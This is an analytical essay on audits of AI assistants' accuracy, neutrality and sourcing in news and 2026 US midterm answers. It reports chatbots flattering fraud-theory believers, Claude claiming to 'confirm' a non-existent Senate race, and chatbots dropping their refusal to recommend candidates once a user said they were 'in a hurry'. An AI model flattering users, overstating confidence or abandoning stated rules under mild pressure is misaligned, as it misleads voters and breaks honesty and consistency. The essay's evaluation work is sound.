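Answer length explains much of the difference between Gemini and Grok. Their claims were false about equally often, at 3.1% and 3.6%, but Grok made two thirds more claims per answer. If Gemini made as many claims per answer as Grok, its expected share of faulty answers would rise from 30% to 45%. A developer could therefore improve its model's pass rate by having it make fewer claims per answer.

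The false-claim rate, which was below 5% for every model, is more useful to someone who copies one figure from an answer, while the share of answers with any error is more useful to someone who forwards the whole answer. Neither measure accounts for how serious an error is. A share price that is a few dollars off counts the same as Gemini's statement that health insurance premiums under the Affordable Care Act were rising by 65–67% in Arkansas, where the approved average increase was about 22%.

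### Turning expert standards into AI judges

Forum AI first shows its senior experts real AI answers and asks them to explain their verdicts. Its staff turn the reasoning the experts share into rules, with examples of passes and failures. Specialists then apply the rules independently to a few hundred items. When they keep disagreeing, it is usually because a rule is unclear, so the staff rewrite it.

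Once the rules are final, an AI coding agent repeatedly revises the judge's instructions wherever its verdicts differ from the experts'. The experts' labels stay fixed, so the judge has to move towards the experts and not the other way round. Forum AI then tests the judge on new items. There is a separate judge for each kind of decision, and this is how they did:

| Decision | Agreement between experts (alpha) | Judge's match with the final expert label |
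|---|---|---|
| What type of source is this? | 0.83 | 79% |
| Is the outlet state-controlled? | 0.69 | 97% |
| Is the answer neutral? | 0.72 | 86% |
| Which way does it lean? | 0.65 | 78% |
| Is the claim supported? | 0.39 | 74% |

Forum AI's neutrality judge reached 86% agreement with the expert consensus, and the judge used for the accuracy results did noticeably worse. The company's launch post gives the 86% figure for its judges generally.

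Goldfarb and colleagues also tested whether a capable model could judge sources without the experts' guidance. They asked two AI coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, to write their own rules for judging sources. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two systems scored 0.30 and 0.03 for agreement with the experts about which sources were bad, compared with 0.79 for the expert-guided judge. So a model can't easily reproduce Forum AI's standards on its own, but this result doesn't show that the standards are right.

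The source scores are the least informative part of NewsBench. Even the expert-guided judge's scores for whole answers correlated with the experts' at only 0.37 and differed from them by 12.8 points on average, more than the 7.8-point gap between Claude and Grok. Averaging over thousands of answers reduces the judge's random errors but not its consistent ones. The source score also depends only on the type of outlet and whether a state controls it, so an answer can score well while citing pages that don't support its claims. This may explain how Claude had the best source scores but so many errors.

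About 15% of all answers, and 35% of those on foreign policy, cited at least one state-controlled foreign outlet. When asked "What form of government does the United States have?", Claude cited Global Times, a Chinese state tabloid. Citing such an outlet isn't the same as repeating its propaganda. Huo (2026) reported in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that when NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, the chatbots mostly debunked them.

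### Why experts agreed less about facts

Krippendorff's alpha compares how often raters disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

If two experts each mark 20% of claims false, they would disagree by chance on 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the claims. An alpha of 0.39 then means that they actually disagreed on about 20%. For neutrality, if half the labels were passes, chance disagreement would be 50%, and an alpha of 0.72 would mean that the experts disagreed on 14%.

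Rare categories may account for part of the gap between the alphas of 0.39 for claims and 0.72 for neutrality. Alpha corrects for chance agreement, which is high when two people nearly always answer "true", so it can be low even when they rarely disagree. If only 4% of claims were false, two experts who agreed on 95% of all claims would have an alpha of 0.35. However, Forum AI deliberately made about a fifth of its test claims false, so rarity can't explain the whole difference. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.26–0.51 for claims and 0.60–0.83 for neutrality, also don't overlap.

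It is still surprising that the experts agreed more on neutrality than on accuracy, since a claim about a date or a dollar amount ought to be easier to judge than fairness. I suspect the main reason is that on neutrality the experts followed Forum AI's flowchart, while the fact-checkers had to find their own evidence and decide how strict to be, as with the claim about "most states" and the UN Security Council. High agreement on neutrality shows that the flowchart is clear, and two experts with opposite ideas of fairness could both follow it.

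Accuracy is therefore easier to judge than neutrality only when the question is narrow, as in the tests of memory. Assistants' answers about the news often contain words such as "most", "all" and "effectively", which turn a checkable fact into a matter of degree. For instance, one answer from Grok included the claim that US assessments found no effective Iranian navy or air force still operational. Public reporting described Iran's forces as degraded, so whether the claim is an error depends partly on what "effective" means.

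Forum AI's target for alpha is 0.67. Its factual standard falls well short of that, and its standard for the direction of lean falls just short. Goldfarb and colleagues left factual accuracy out of their validation because it was at an earlier stage. The accuracy column has the weakest support, even though it separates the four models most sharply.

### How much weight the results can bear

When the fact-checking judge made a mistake on the test claims, it usually rejected a claim that the experts had accepted. In the main run, it called fewer than 5% of any model's claims false, so it can't have rejected true claims nearly as often there, and the test claims were probably harder than usual. But the judge's small error rate, like the model's, adds up over a long answer. If the judge wrongly rejected one true claim in 100, it would fail about 16% of answers made up of 17 true claims.

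Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had called false and the experts had called true. They found that the judge was right or the claim was ambiguous in 60% of these cases. Wilde and colleagues estimate that about 85% of all the judge's "false" verdicts were correct or defensible. If that holds for the main run, Claude's false-claim rate would fall from 4.3% to about 3.7%, which wouldn't change the overall conclusions.

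The choice of judges is more worrying. The fact-checking judge runs partly on GPT-5.5, the model that came first on facts, and the neutrality judge runs on Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor of a model that did well on neutrality. If a judge is prone to the same mistake as the model it is checking, or finds the same bad web page, it will miss the mistake. Forum AI could test for this by comparing the judge with the experts separately for each model. Web search may not be enough to prevent such misses. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) found that models need hand-picked material to check political claims reliably, even when they can reason and search.

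Forum AI also has a commercial interest in the results. It charges a monthly fee for evaluating AI systems and supplies AI companies with training data, according to Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025). Its investors include the venture fund of Perplexity, a competitor of the companies Forum AI tested. This doesn't make the results wrong, and Forum AI isn't grading its own assistant, but a company that sells evaluations benefits from showing that models need them. Outsiders also can't repeat the test, because Forum AI keeps the prompts secret so that developers can't train for them. Anthropic said it would welcome the chance to review the underlying data, and the other three companies didn't comment, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, a reprinted Bloomberg story.

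The answers came through the companies' APIs, not from the apps that most people use. Forum AI set all four models to reason at length and told them to be accurate and to admit uncertainty, so people using a free app may well get less careful answers. But the apps have their own system prompts, some of which ask for even-handedness, so their answers could be more neutral. Experts wrote many of the test prompts to make the models fail, so the 41% figure doesn't measure how often Claude's everyday answers contain an error. The companies have since released newer models, and Forum AI appears to have published only the May 2026 results.

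Forum AI opened its launch post with the finding that an answer about the midterms had a 90% chance of being flawed. An answer counted as flawed if it had a factual error, a clear partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet. A combined rate like this is always at least as high as the rate for any one fault. The Star reports that nearly 36% of election answers had a factual error.

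It is still unclear how the total reaches 90%. Across all topics, 23% of answers failed on neutrality and about 15% cited state media. Adding these to the 36% gives only 74%, even if no answer had two faults. Either neutrality failures and state media citations were much more common on election prompts, or Forum AI also counted other kinds of poor source. Commercial sources, such as an online ammunition shop cited on gun laws, appeared in over 45% of all answers. The post doesn't give the separate rates needed to tell which explanation is right. Its election topics also include Iran, the economy and AI, so the 90% is weak evidence about whether an assistant can tell someone where to vote.

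The Star also quotes Forum AI as saying that the most professional-looking answers with the strongest citations were the most likely to contain errors. Claude fits this pattern, but Grok had the weakest sources and slightly more faulty answers than Claude. The published scores for the four models therefore don't support the claim, though it might hold when individual answers are compared.

### Do truth and neutrality conflict?

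ChatGPT was the most accurate model in NewsBench, and its slanted answers were the most lopsidedly left-wing. Four models are too few to establish that making a model more truthful pushes it to the left, and Gemini was both more neutral and more accurate than Grok.

In an older but more direct test of the idea, *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models, which score answers during an assistant's training, to prefer true statements to false ones. They used three sizes of a small open model and four sets of facts, including school science and facts about entities from Wikipedia, and removed the few political examples. The 12 resulting reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. Eleven of them gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on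 average, and larger models usually favored them more strongly.

To check whether the true statements merely sounded more left-wing, the researchers trained a very simple model that used only short runs of words. It showed a similar lean on just one of the four sets, the one written by GPT-4 and Gemini. So wording doesn't explain most of the effect, and the cause is still unknown.

The result is weak evidence that left-wing positions are truer. A statement for or against the death penalty is largely a value judgement, so a model that had learned only to recognise facts should favour neither side. Yet these models favoured the right on the death penalty and taxes. They favoured the left most strongly on labour unions and were close to even on the minimum wage. The models may have learned from their original training text that certain political positions tend to appear alongside scientific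 writing. Another possible cause is that GPT-3.5, which wrote the statements, expressed one side better.

*Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) later compared models with German parties using the Wahl-O-Mat, a popular voting guide, and also found that larger models sat closer to left-leaning parties. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found that models' political behaviour closely tracks the political content of their training data, which is a simpler explanation than truthfulness. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) goes much further and argues that aligned models inevitably lean left. Grok doesn't fit that view well, because its slanted answers in NewsBench leaned mostly right.

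These studies mainly measure which positions a model prefers. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) objects that such tests don't show whether ideology distorts a model's answers about checkable facts. Forum AI found one possible case of such distortion. When comparing childcare costs, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all exaggerated how unusual the United States is by overstating American costs, understating foreign ones or misreading international figures. Correcting those errors would make the answers both more accurate and less slanted.

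Accuracy and neutrality are more likely to conflict when someone asks for the best case for each side. In a 2025 study by Lin and colleagues, more than 2,300 Americans chatted with an AI model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. The researchers told the model to stick to facts, and ran similar experiments around elections in Canada and Poland. Most of the claims they checked were accurate, but claims in favour of right-leaning candidates were substantially less accurate across countries and models (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*).

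Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models have more information about one side than the other. The models could also be repeating what each candidate's supporters write, in which case the difference would come from the campaigns. Either way, a developer whose model helps both sides equally may still be giving one side more false statements, and a test of even-handedness might not detect this.

A developer could ask for equal effort without demanding an equal number of arguments. This need not leave one side with a less convincing case, because false claims don't appear to help persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) studied conversations between AI models and nearly 77,000 people on 707 political issues. The models that gave the most information were the most persuasive and also made the most errors, but inaccurate claims added no detectable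 persuasive force once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. An assistant arguing for either candidate could therefore replace its false claims with true ones, where it can find them, and probably be just as convincing.

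## Election questions, where voting facts meet requests for advice

Before the US midterms of 3 November 2026, people asked AI assistants questions with a right answer, such as the registration deadline for a given state and way of registering, and questions that depend on what the voter cares about, such as whom to vote for. According to The New Republic (2026), a woman in Los Angeles County photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. A man in Baltimore who had spent about 20 hours researching his previous ballot finished this one in an hour with Claude's summaries of the candidates. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies how persuasive AI is, uploaded an hour-long video of a school board forum and asked which candidate was his closest match.

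Good voting advice depends on correct facts. If an assistant puts a voter in the wrong congressional district, even a fair comparison will cover candidates who aren't on that voter's ballot. Mistakes about voting are also hard to undo, because someone who misses a deadline may have to wait for the next election.

### Registering and casting a ballot

Voting rules are settled facts, but they differ between states and change between elections, so they are difficult for a model trained on older text. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies disinformation. In June 2026 the researchers asked each model 15 questions about each of ten states, in both English and Spanish, with web search available. Seven analysts then compared the models' answers with reference answers that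 the researchers had compiled beforehand from official sources.

In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete. Another 16% were incomplete, and 12% were outdated or wrong. GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% accurate and complete, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash with 84%. Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored between 61% and 66%.

The ISD team says only the 12% could seriously mislead voters. But under its coding rules, an answer is incomplete if the core is correct and a voter who follows it could still miss a deadline, be turned away or lose a ballot. If the analysts applied that rule strictly, 29% of the answers could have led someone to lose their vote. Some of the omissions in the report seem milder, so the real share is probably between 12% and 29%.

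Many of the wrong answers were out of date. Arizona voters whose signature doesn't match the one on file have a few days to confirm that the ballot is theirs. For 2026 the limit was five calendar days after Election Day, but every model except Gemini gave the old limit of five business days at least once. The old limit would put the deadline on Tuesday 10 November instead of Sunday 8 November, so a voter who relied on it could have acted too late. All six models also gave the answer, in at least one language, that a missing or incorrect date on the envelope could invalidate a Pennsylvania mail ballot, although a court had ruled otherwise in 2025. This mistake is less harmful because a voter who believes it will mostly take more care over the date.

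The models answered narrow questions better than broad ones. Utah asks mail voters for four digits of an identification number, but in 2026 officials could check the signature instead if the digits were missing. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, the models mentioned the signature check in 10 of 12 answers. On three broader questions about voting by mail, they mentioned the digits in only 9 of 36 answers, and the signature check in 4 of those 9. Someone who asks about each step separately will probably learn more than someone who asks how to vote by mail.

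Only a third of the answers without a citation were complete, most likely because the model had answered from memory. Among Spanish answers without a citation, fewer than one in ten were complete.

Spanish answers were worse overall, with 55% accurate and complete. Every model scored lower in Spanish, with drops ranging from 7 points for GPT-5.5 to more than 20 for Gemini, DeepSeek and Muse Spark. On "Can I vote by mail?", 77% of English answers were complete, compared with 42% of Spanish answers. Incomplete answers accounted for nearly two thirds of the overall drop, even though Spanish answers were at least as long as English ones. Someone asking in Spanish was more likely to get an answer that sounded correct but left out a deadline or an accepted form of identification. The BBC-based news test found much smaller gaps for most languages, but it used multiple-choice questions, which can't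 detect omissions.

A second audit covered the last weeks of the campaign. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) had the consulting firm Dewey Square Group put real voter questions to Claude, ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's two AI search features. NPR reported the October results, which Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises. On voting logistics, 13.9% of the answers were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9%, the error could mislead a voter, for example into skipping a required step or going to vote on the wrong day.

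Error rates varied widely around the average. About a third of Claude's answers on voting were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If all seven products answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, an error that could cause voters to miss their chance to register.

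Anthropic objected that IFPG did part of its research through the developer interface (API), where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The objection is fair in principle, because Anthropic brings official voting information from Democracy Works, a nonprofit partner, into conversations on Claude.ai, and a test through the API could miss it. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar, but outsiders can't check this internal comparison. ISD also used the API for every model except Muse Spark, so its low score for Claude doesn't establish how Claude.ai performs either.

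### Finding out who is on the ballot

The Washington Post asked six chatbots for complete voter guides for addresses in every US county and analysed more than 3,000 of the guides (Schaul and Duncan, 2026, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*). In 48% of them, the chatbot didn't say which congressional district the address was in, although every voter had a House race on the ballot. When it named a district, it was wrong 22% of the time. So about 41% of the guides gave the right district and 11% gave a wrong one.

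Claude and Alexa+ named the wrong district for more than a fifth of addresses. ChatGPT, Google AI Mode and Perplexity made the fewest such errors, but only because they usually named no district. Memory tests have the same trade-off, since a model can avoid errors by abstaining. Abstaining is a poor substitute for an answer here, because official lookup tools can match an address to a district. It is still much better than naming the wrong district, if the assistant says what is missing and links to the tool.

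Some guides listed races that didn't exist. ChatGPT included a US Senate election in Missouri, which had none in 2026. Given an address in Wyoming, Claude wrote that it could "confirm" a Senate race between two people who were in fact running for state treasurer and superintendent of public instruction. Most guides included a warning or a referral to official sources, but Schaul and Duncan found that it often came after hundreds of words of confident and partly incorrect text.

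*AI and Elections* (2026), by States United, a nonprofit that works on election administration, covers ChatGPT and the AI answers in Google search. It suggests that assistants can refer people elsewhere when they have to. In January and February 2026, ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election site in 88% of its answers about polling places, but in only 34% of its other answers. ChatGPT can't tell people where to vote without their address, so it sends them to the state. It can more easily answer other questions directly, such as when registration closes, and it usually leaves out the referral when answering them.

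ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor were incomplete in 88.9% of answers. Arizona accounted for much of the problem, since it had at least nine declared candidates and more were still filing. ChatGPT relied heavily on Wikipedia instead of the states' filing records. States United calls this a structural limit of systems that retrieve pages only periodically. That seems too pessimistic, since an assistant can open a state's filing page when someone asks. Incomplete lists are also unfair, because voters can't consider candidates whose names never appear, and lesser-known candidates are probably the most likely to be left out.

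### Claims of election fraud

Assistants did better on a factual but politically disputed question: whether widespread fraud decides US elections. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested the major chatbots with recurring fraud theories, such as rigged voting machines and fake ballots that appear after polls close. The researchers posed as believers and kept questioning the answers. Every chatbot still disputed every theory, co-author Lawrence Norden told Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*.

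Norden had expected the chatbots to give in, because they tend to agree with their users. They flattered users, often by praising their patriotism or sympathising with their suspicions, but still presented the contrary evidence. This fits the finding that a user's opinion hardly changes what most assistants say about climate change, although it does change what several of them say about abortion.

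ISD's results are similar. It wrote five leading questions for each state, based on false or misleading claims about topics such as noncitizen voting and ballot drop boxes. The models refuted the claim in 91% of the English answers and 89% of the Spanish ones, and affirmed it in 4 of 300 English answers and 7 of 300 Spanish ones. Most of the rest were ambiguous. Muse Spark hedged in 22% of its English answers and Gemini in 18%, while no other model hedged in more than 4%. A model did most of the scoring, and analysts checked only a 5% sample, so differences of a few points mean little.

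Hedging can be accurate rather than a sign of false balance. Five of the six models failed to refute a claim about ballot harvesting (collecting other people's ballots and returning them) in North Carolina. But the state ordered a new congressional election in 2019 because an operative had collected absentee ballots illegally. Denying that this ever happens there would be wrong, so an accurate answer has to separate the real case from the general claim.

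The details were less reliable than the conclusions. In the Brennan Center's test, a third of the answers had a factual error and a third had a broken link or misleading citation. Half had at least one of these faults, so about a sixth had both. Many of the broken links led to government pages that the Trump administration had taken down. A suspicious user who clicks on a broken link may well trust the correct conclusion less.

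New claims are a harder test because fact-checkers haven't yet written about them. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its false claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Norden finds it somewhat reassuring that most new fraud stories reuse old themes, but a story about one candidate's private conduct doesn't. The Brennan Center also found chatbots uniformly poor at recognising AI-generated images, including images they had made themselves.

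### Why the error rates differ

The published error rates run from zero to about a third:

| Audit | When | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United | January–February 2026 | Common voter questions, three states | 0% with a factual error |
| ISD | June 2026 | Voting rules in ten states, in English | 12% wrong or outdated, 16% incomplete |
| Brennan Center | Published August 2026 | Repeated fraud theories | 33% with a factual error |
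| IFPG | October 2026 | Real questions on voting logistics | 13.9% wrong or outdated |
| Washington Post | Published October 2026 | A full voter guide for an address | 11% with the wrong district, 48% with none |

Much of the spread comes from what each group counted as an error. If an assistant correctly explained how to request a mail ballot but left out the deadline, States United would record no error because the answer contained no false statement, whereas ISD would mark it incomplete. IFPG's 13.9% is best compared with ISD's similar figure of 12%, since both cover wrong and outdated information about procedure. The answers about fraud that the Brennan Center checked could be marked wrong for any incorrect detail in the argument, much like the election answers in which Forum AI found errors nearly 36% of the time.

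The questions also differed in difficulty. ISD chose states where rules had recently changed or were in dispute, and warns that its results don't represent the whole country. To produce a voter guide, an assistant must find the district, then every race, then every candidate, so it has many more chances to make a mistake than when it answers a question about one deadline.

Apps may have extra safeguards, and the format of their answers can also affect a study's results. Around 2 February 2026, in the middle of the States United study, Google began replacing its written answers to many election questions with lists of links. At least 79 of the study's 402 answers were such lists, which contain no statements that could be wrong. This makes the 0% error rate less impressive, though ChatGPT still wrote full answers and also had no recorded errors. When States United asked Google's AI why the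 format had changed, the reasons it gave included making search easier to monetise, but a model's answer is not reliable evidence of its maker's motives.

Finally, the products changed during the year. In September and October 2025, States United found errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's. A few months later, it found none. The earlier round covered six states and the later one three, so some of the improvement may not be real. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), the company's own partnership with Democracy Works was due to start in autumn 2026, which was after ISD had finished testing. OpenAI and Amazon also appeared to change how their chatbots handled voter guides after the Post contacted them. Amazon said it had paused the feature in Alexa.

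A ranking of products that several audits agree on is therefore more informative than any single rate. ChatGPT did well on voting procedure in both the ISD and IFPG tests. Claude did poorly in both, and also in the Post's test of districts. The Post's reporters were apparently using the consumer product, since they describe the link to a partner site that Claude adds below its answers. Anthropic's point about the API wouldn't explain the Post's result.

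The errors in 2024 were cruder. During that year's presidential primaries, the AI Democracy Projects and the nonprofit newsroom Proof News found that AI models gave inaccurate election information more than half the time, according to CBS News' *AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says*. Google's Gemini got nearly two thirds of its answers wrong. According to PBS, Meta's Llama 2 answered that Californians could vote by text message through Vote by Text, a service that doesn't exist. OpenAI had promised to direct people to the official information site CanIVote.org, but none of the GPT-4 answers collected for Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* mentioned it.

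The 2024 and 2026 rates aren't directly comparable because the older test used different questions and also marked answers down for being harmful or incomplete. But assistants have mostly stopped inventing voting methods, and now tend to make mistakes that voters are much less likely to notice, such as giving last year's deadline, leaving out an exception or naming the wrong district.

### Asking whom to vote for

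NPR tested whether five chatbots would recommend candidates in New York's state races. Its reporters posed as three voters: a liberal in Brooklyn focused on abortion rights, a conservative in western New York who opposed gun regulations, and an independent in Brooklyn worried about the cost of living. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI all declined at first. The reporters then added that the user was "in a hurry". After two or three prompts, every chatbot except Gemini gave the liberal and the conservative a list of candidates to consider, but none gave one to the independent.

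Grok first wrote that it couldn't and wouldn't tell the user whom to vote for, then gave a "simple, quick list". IFPG's researchers call this a leaky refusal. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center told NPR that if companies have a rule against recommending candidates, "it has to work every time".

The lists may not have broken the companies' rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to avoid sharing political opinions, but OpenAI lets ChatGPT take a side when explicitly asked. Anthropic told NPR that Claude's two lists were responses to the criteria in the prompts. That reasonably describes at least part of the task, since the voter had already supplied the value judgement and which state senate candidates oppose gun regulation is a factual question.

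Nearly every candidate promises to lower the cost of living, so a list for the independent would require a judgement about whose policies would work, which is an open empirical question. The chatbots may have declined to give one for this reason, or because the prompt didn't point to either party. NPR's test was too small to tell. Even the liberal's and the conservative's lists involved some judgement, since a voter who opposes gun control may also care about schools, and a list based on one issue implicitly gives all others no weight.

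The inconsistency is harder to defend, because a user's hurry is no reason to drop a rule about political advice. The initial refusal only inconveniences people who don't know how to get around it. An assistant could give everyone the same help from the start by setting out the candidates' positions on the issues the user named, with sources, and saying which of the user's other concerns might affect the choice.

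OpenAI said that NPR's experiment was designed to elicit a particular response and didn't reflect how most people use ChatGPT. The Algorithms+Elections Project offers some support for this, since ChatGPT almost never recommended a candidate to the ordinary users in it. But the leaks NPR found took only two or three prompts, and people who want an answer ask again.

Anthropic said that people asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US Claude conversations in a sample from late September, and that it had since updated Claude's default instructions to handle these requests better. That small share may understate how much the requests matter, because the sample ended more than five weeks before Election Day and most conversations with Claude have nothing to do with politics. The number of people asking would be a more informative measure.

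Advice may also vary with what an assistant knows about the user. MIT researchers who are studying the answers voters receive told Hsu that it was too early for firm conclusions about systematic bias or accuracy (*Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*). According to The New Republic, the Federal Trade Commission proposed in the summer of 2026 that a company may be committing consumer fraud if it steers its chatbot towards "undisclosed ideological objectives". A list that follows a user's own stated criteria would not seem to fit that description.

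### Partisan sites that look like local news

An assistant that matches candidates to a voter's concerns needs a source for the candidates' positions. Political groups have begun to supply one through websites that look like local newspapers but exist to promote a party or a candidate. In Alaska, American Independent Media was behind The Alaska Independent, and the Republican-aligned One Nation was behind The Alaska Navigator.

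NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked seven chatbots election questions involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning lookalike sites. The chatbots cited at least one partisan lookalike in 48.2% of their 168 answers, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). In 7.7% of the answers, such a site was the only source named in the answer's text. Only one answer told the user that the site was partisan.

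ChatGPT cited these sites most often, in 70.8% of its answers, and Grok least often, in 29.2%. If each chatbot gave 24 answers, which would fit the percentages, ChatGPT cited the sites in 17 and Grok in 7, so the order in the middle of the ranking could easily change in another test. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of all answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The progressive networks were publishing much more at the time, so this difference doesn't show that the chatbots prefer left-wing sources.

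NewsGuard sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that shows its source ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, so it benefits when people worry about chatbots' sources. It also built its questions around these lookalike sites, so the 48.2% measures how often the chatbots relied on them for subjects the sites cover. The rate across all election questions is surely lower. These caveats do little to excuse the missing labels, because a chatbot that cites a party-backed site should label it as one, however rarely this happens.

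Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026) describes a separate NPR test of ChatGPT on competitive House races, which found the same problem. About half of the responses, 19 in all, cited at least one article from a network of such sites. When NPR asked which candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, for having the most detailed published plan. Its source was the Kalamazoo Beacon, a site whose 16 stories were all about McCann. ChatGPT may have been right about the plan. But supporters can make a candidate look better documented than an opponent by publishing articles like these, and a user would take the result for a neutral comparison.

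ISD, by contrast, found no tendency to cite partisan sources. Government sites made up 60% of the citations on voting procedure, and civic nonprofits another 25%. The findings probably differ because the questions did. Every state publishes its registration deadline, but no election office publishes an assessment of which candidate cares most about affordability. Where local newspapers have closed or cut back, a campaign's imitation of one may be the most detailed page a search can find. Sources also varied with the question within IFPG's test, where the chatbots used less trustworthy sites when users repeated criticisms from candidates' opponents.

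Even on factual questions, assistants that use official pages can still pick up errors from unofficial ones. ChatGPT put Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong congressional district because it relied on myvotega.com, a largely AI-generated site whose owner told the Post he was "just a guy with a laptop". He corrected the page after the reporters contacted him. The Ballot Brief, another site produced mostly with AI, had far more reach. Its founder, Ben Torres Ezrick, is a former executive at the video platform Rumble and says he draws on official government sources. In the Post's tests, ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its election answers and Copilot in 75%, as quoted in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026). Claude at first used established voter guides from nonprofits, but by the Post's second round of tests it frequently linked to the Ballot Brief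 too.

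## How people compare assistants and search engines for finding information

The election audits checked assistants against official records. Someone deciding where to ask a question needs to know how assistants compare with search engines, which are the usual alternative and also return errors. An assistant that gets 12% of voting rules wrong is worth avoiding only if the voter would get more accurate answers elsewhere. Few people have seen this comparison tested, so they judge by their own experience and by how an answer looks.

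### Who asks, and about what

About four in ten US adults use chatbots to search for information, according to *Americans and AI 2026*, a February Pew survey of 5,119 people (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). The share is about half among adults under 50 and 20% among those 65 and over. Only 13% of adults get news from chatbots.

More people read AI answers without asking for them. In the same survey, six in ten read the short summaries that a search engine's own model writes above its links. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, found that by August, 77% came across these summaries at least sometimes. According to Plainspoke's newsletter *Tuesday, December 8, 2026* (2026), 59% see them often, up from 45% a year earlier. So people who look something up on Google may also be reading an AI answer.

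Fewer people ask chatbots about politics, though estimates vary with the wording:

- In Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, 8% of adults were using chatbots for this.
- In a May poll of registered voters described by caucusai (2026), in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 15% were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. For Google Search the figure was 62%.
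- In September, 21% of adults had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, according to Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. That question counted intentions, and "AI" may have included search summaries.

Labow also reports that only 12% had used AI or planned to use it to find out how to vote, 10% to find out how to register, and 10% to decide whom to vote for. The questions whose answers are easiest to check weren't the popular ones, perhaps because most voters already know how to vote. People are warier of recommendations. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 63% of adults were uncomfortable with a chatbot helping them choose a candidate, but 24% used chatbots to fact-check things they had seen or heard.

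Chatbots are mostly an extra source of news outside the US, too. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of respondents worldwide use them for news weekly, up from 7% a year earlier, and 1% call AI their main source. Across 45 markets, the most common use was asking follow-up questions (42% of users), which a page of links can't answer directly.

### How far people trust the answers

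Polls on trust in AI appear to disagree widely. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) found that 9% of US adults were extremely or very confident that information from AI is reliable and factual. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 21% thought they could trust it most or almost all of the time. YouGov (2026) found that 47% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information.

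Most of the gap comes from the answer options. Another 41% of AP-NORC's respondents were "somewhat" confident, which brings its total to 50%, close to YouGov's. So about half of US adults have at least moderate trust in AI's accuracy and very few have strong trust. But the share with little or no confidence fell from 64% in 2024 to 49% in 2026.

Trust also seems to depend on the kind of question. In YouGov's polling, trust falls from 47% for accurate information to 32% for unbiased decisions and 23% for ethical ones. When AP-NORC asked about information on the government, chatbots ranked last of 15 sources, with 71% of adults trusting them only a little or not at all. Both findings are indirect evidence about contested questions, because making a decision isn't the same as explaining a debate, and "information about the government" covers tax deadlines as well as policy.

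The Reuters Institute found that 44% of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. A single survey can't show whether users learned from experience that the answers are good, or whether people who already trusted chatbots were more likely to start using them.

People also learn little from experience when errors are hard to see. Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots Has Ticked Up*, found that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots at least sometimes see information they think is inaccurate. This figure doesn't measure the error rate, because it leaves out mistakes nobody noticed, such as a registration deadline from last year, and includes true statements that readers wrongly rejected. Only 29% of these users find it easy to tell what is true, according to Plainspoke.

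### Judging an answer without checking it

Asked in the AP-NORC poll what makes information factual, 71% of people said it was very or extremely important that the information explains how it was gathered, and 63% wanted more than one viewpoint. Only 21% said it was that important for it to contain information they agree with.

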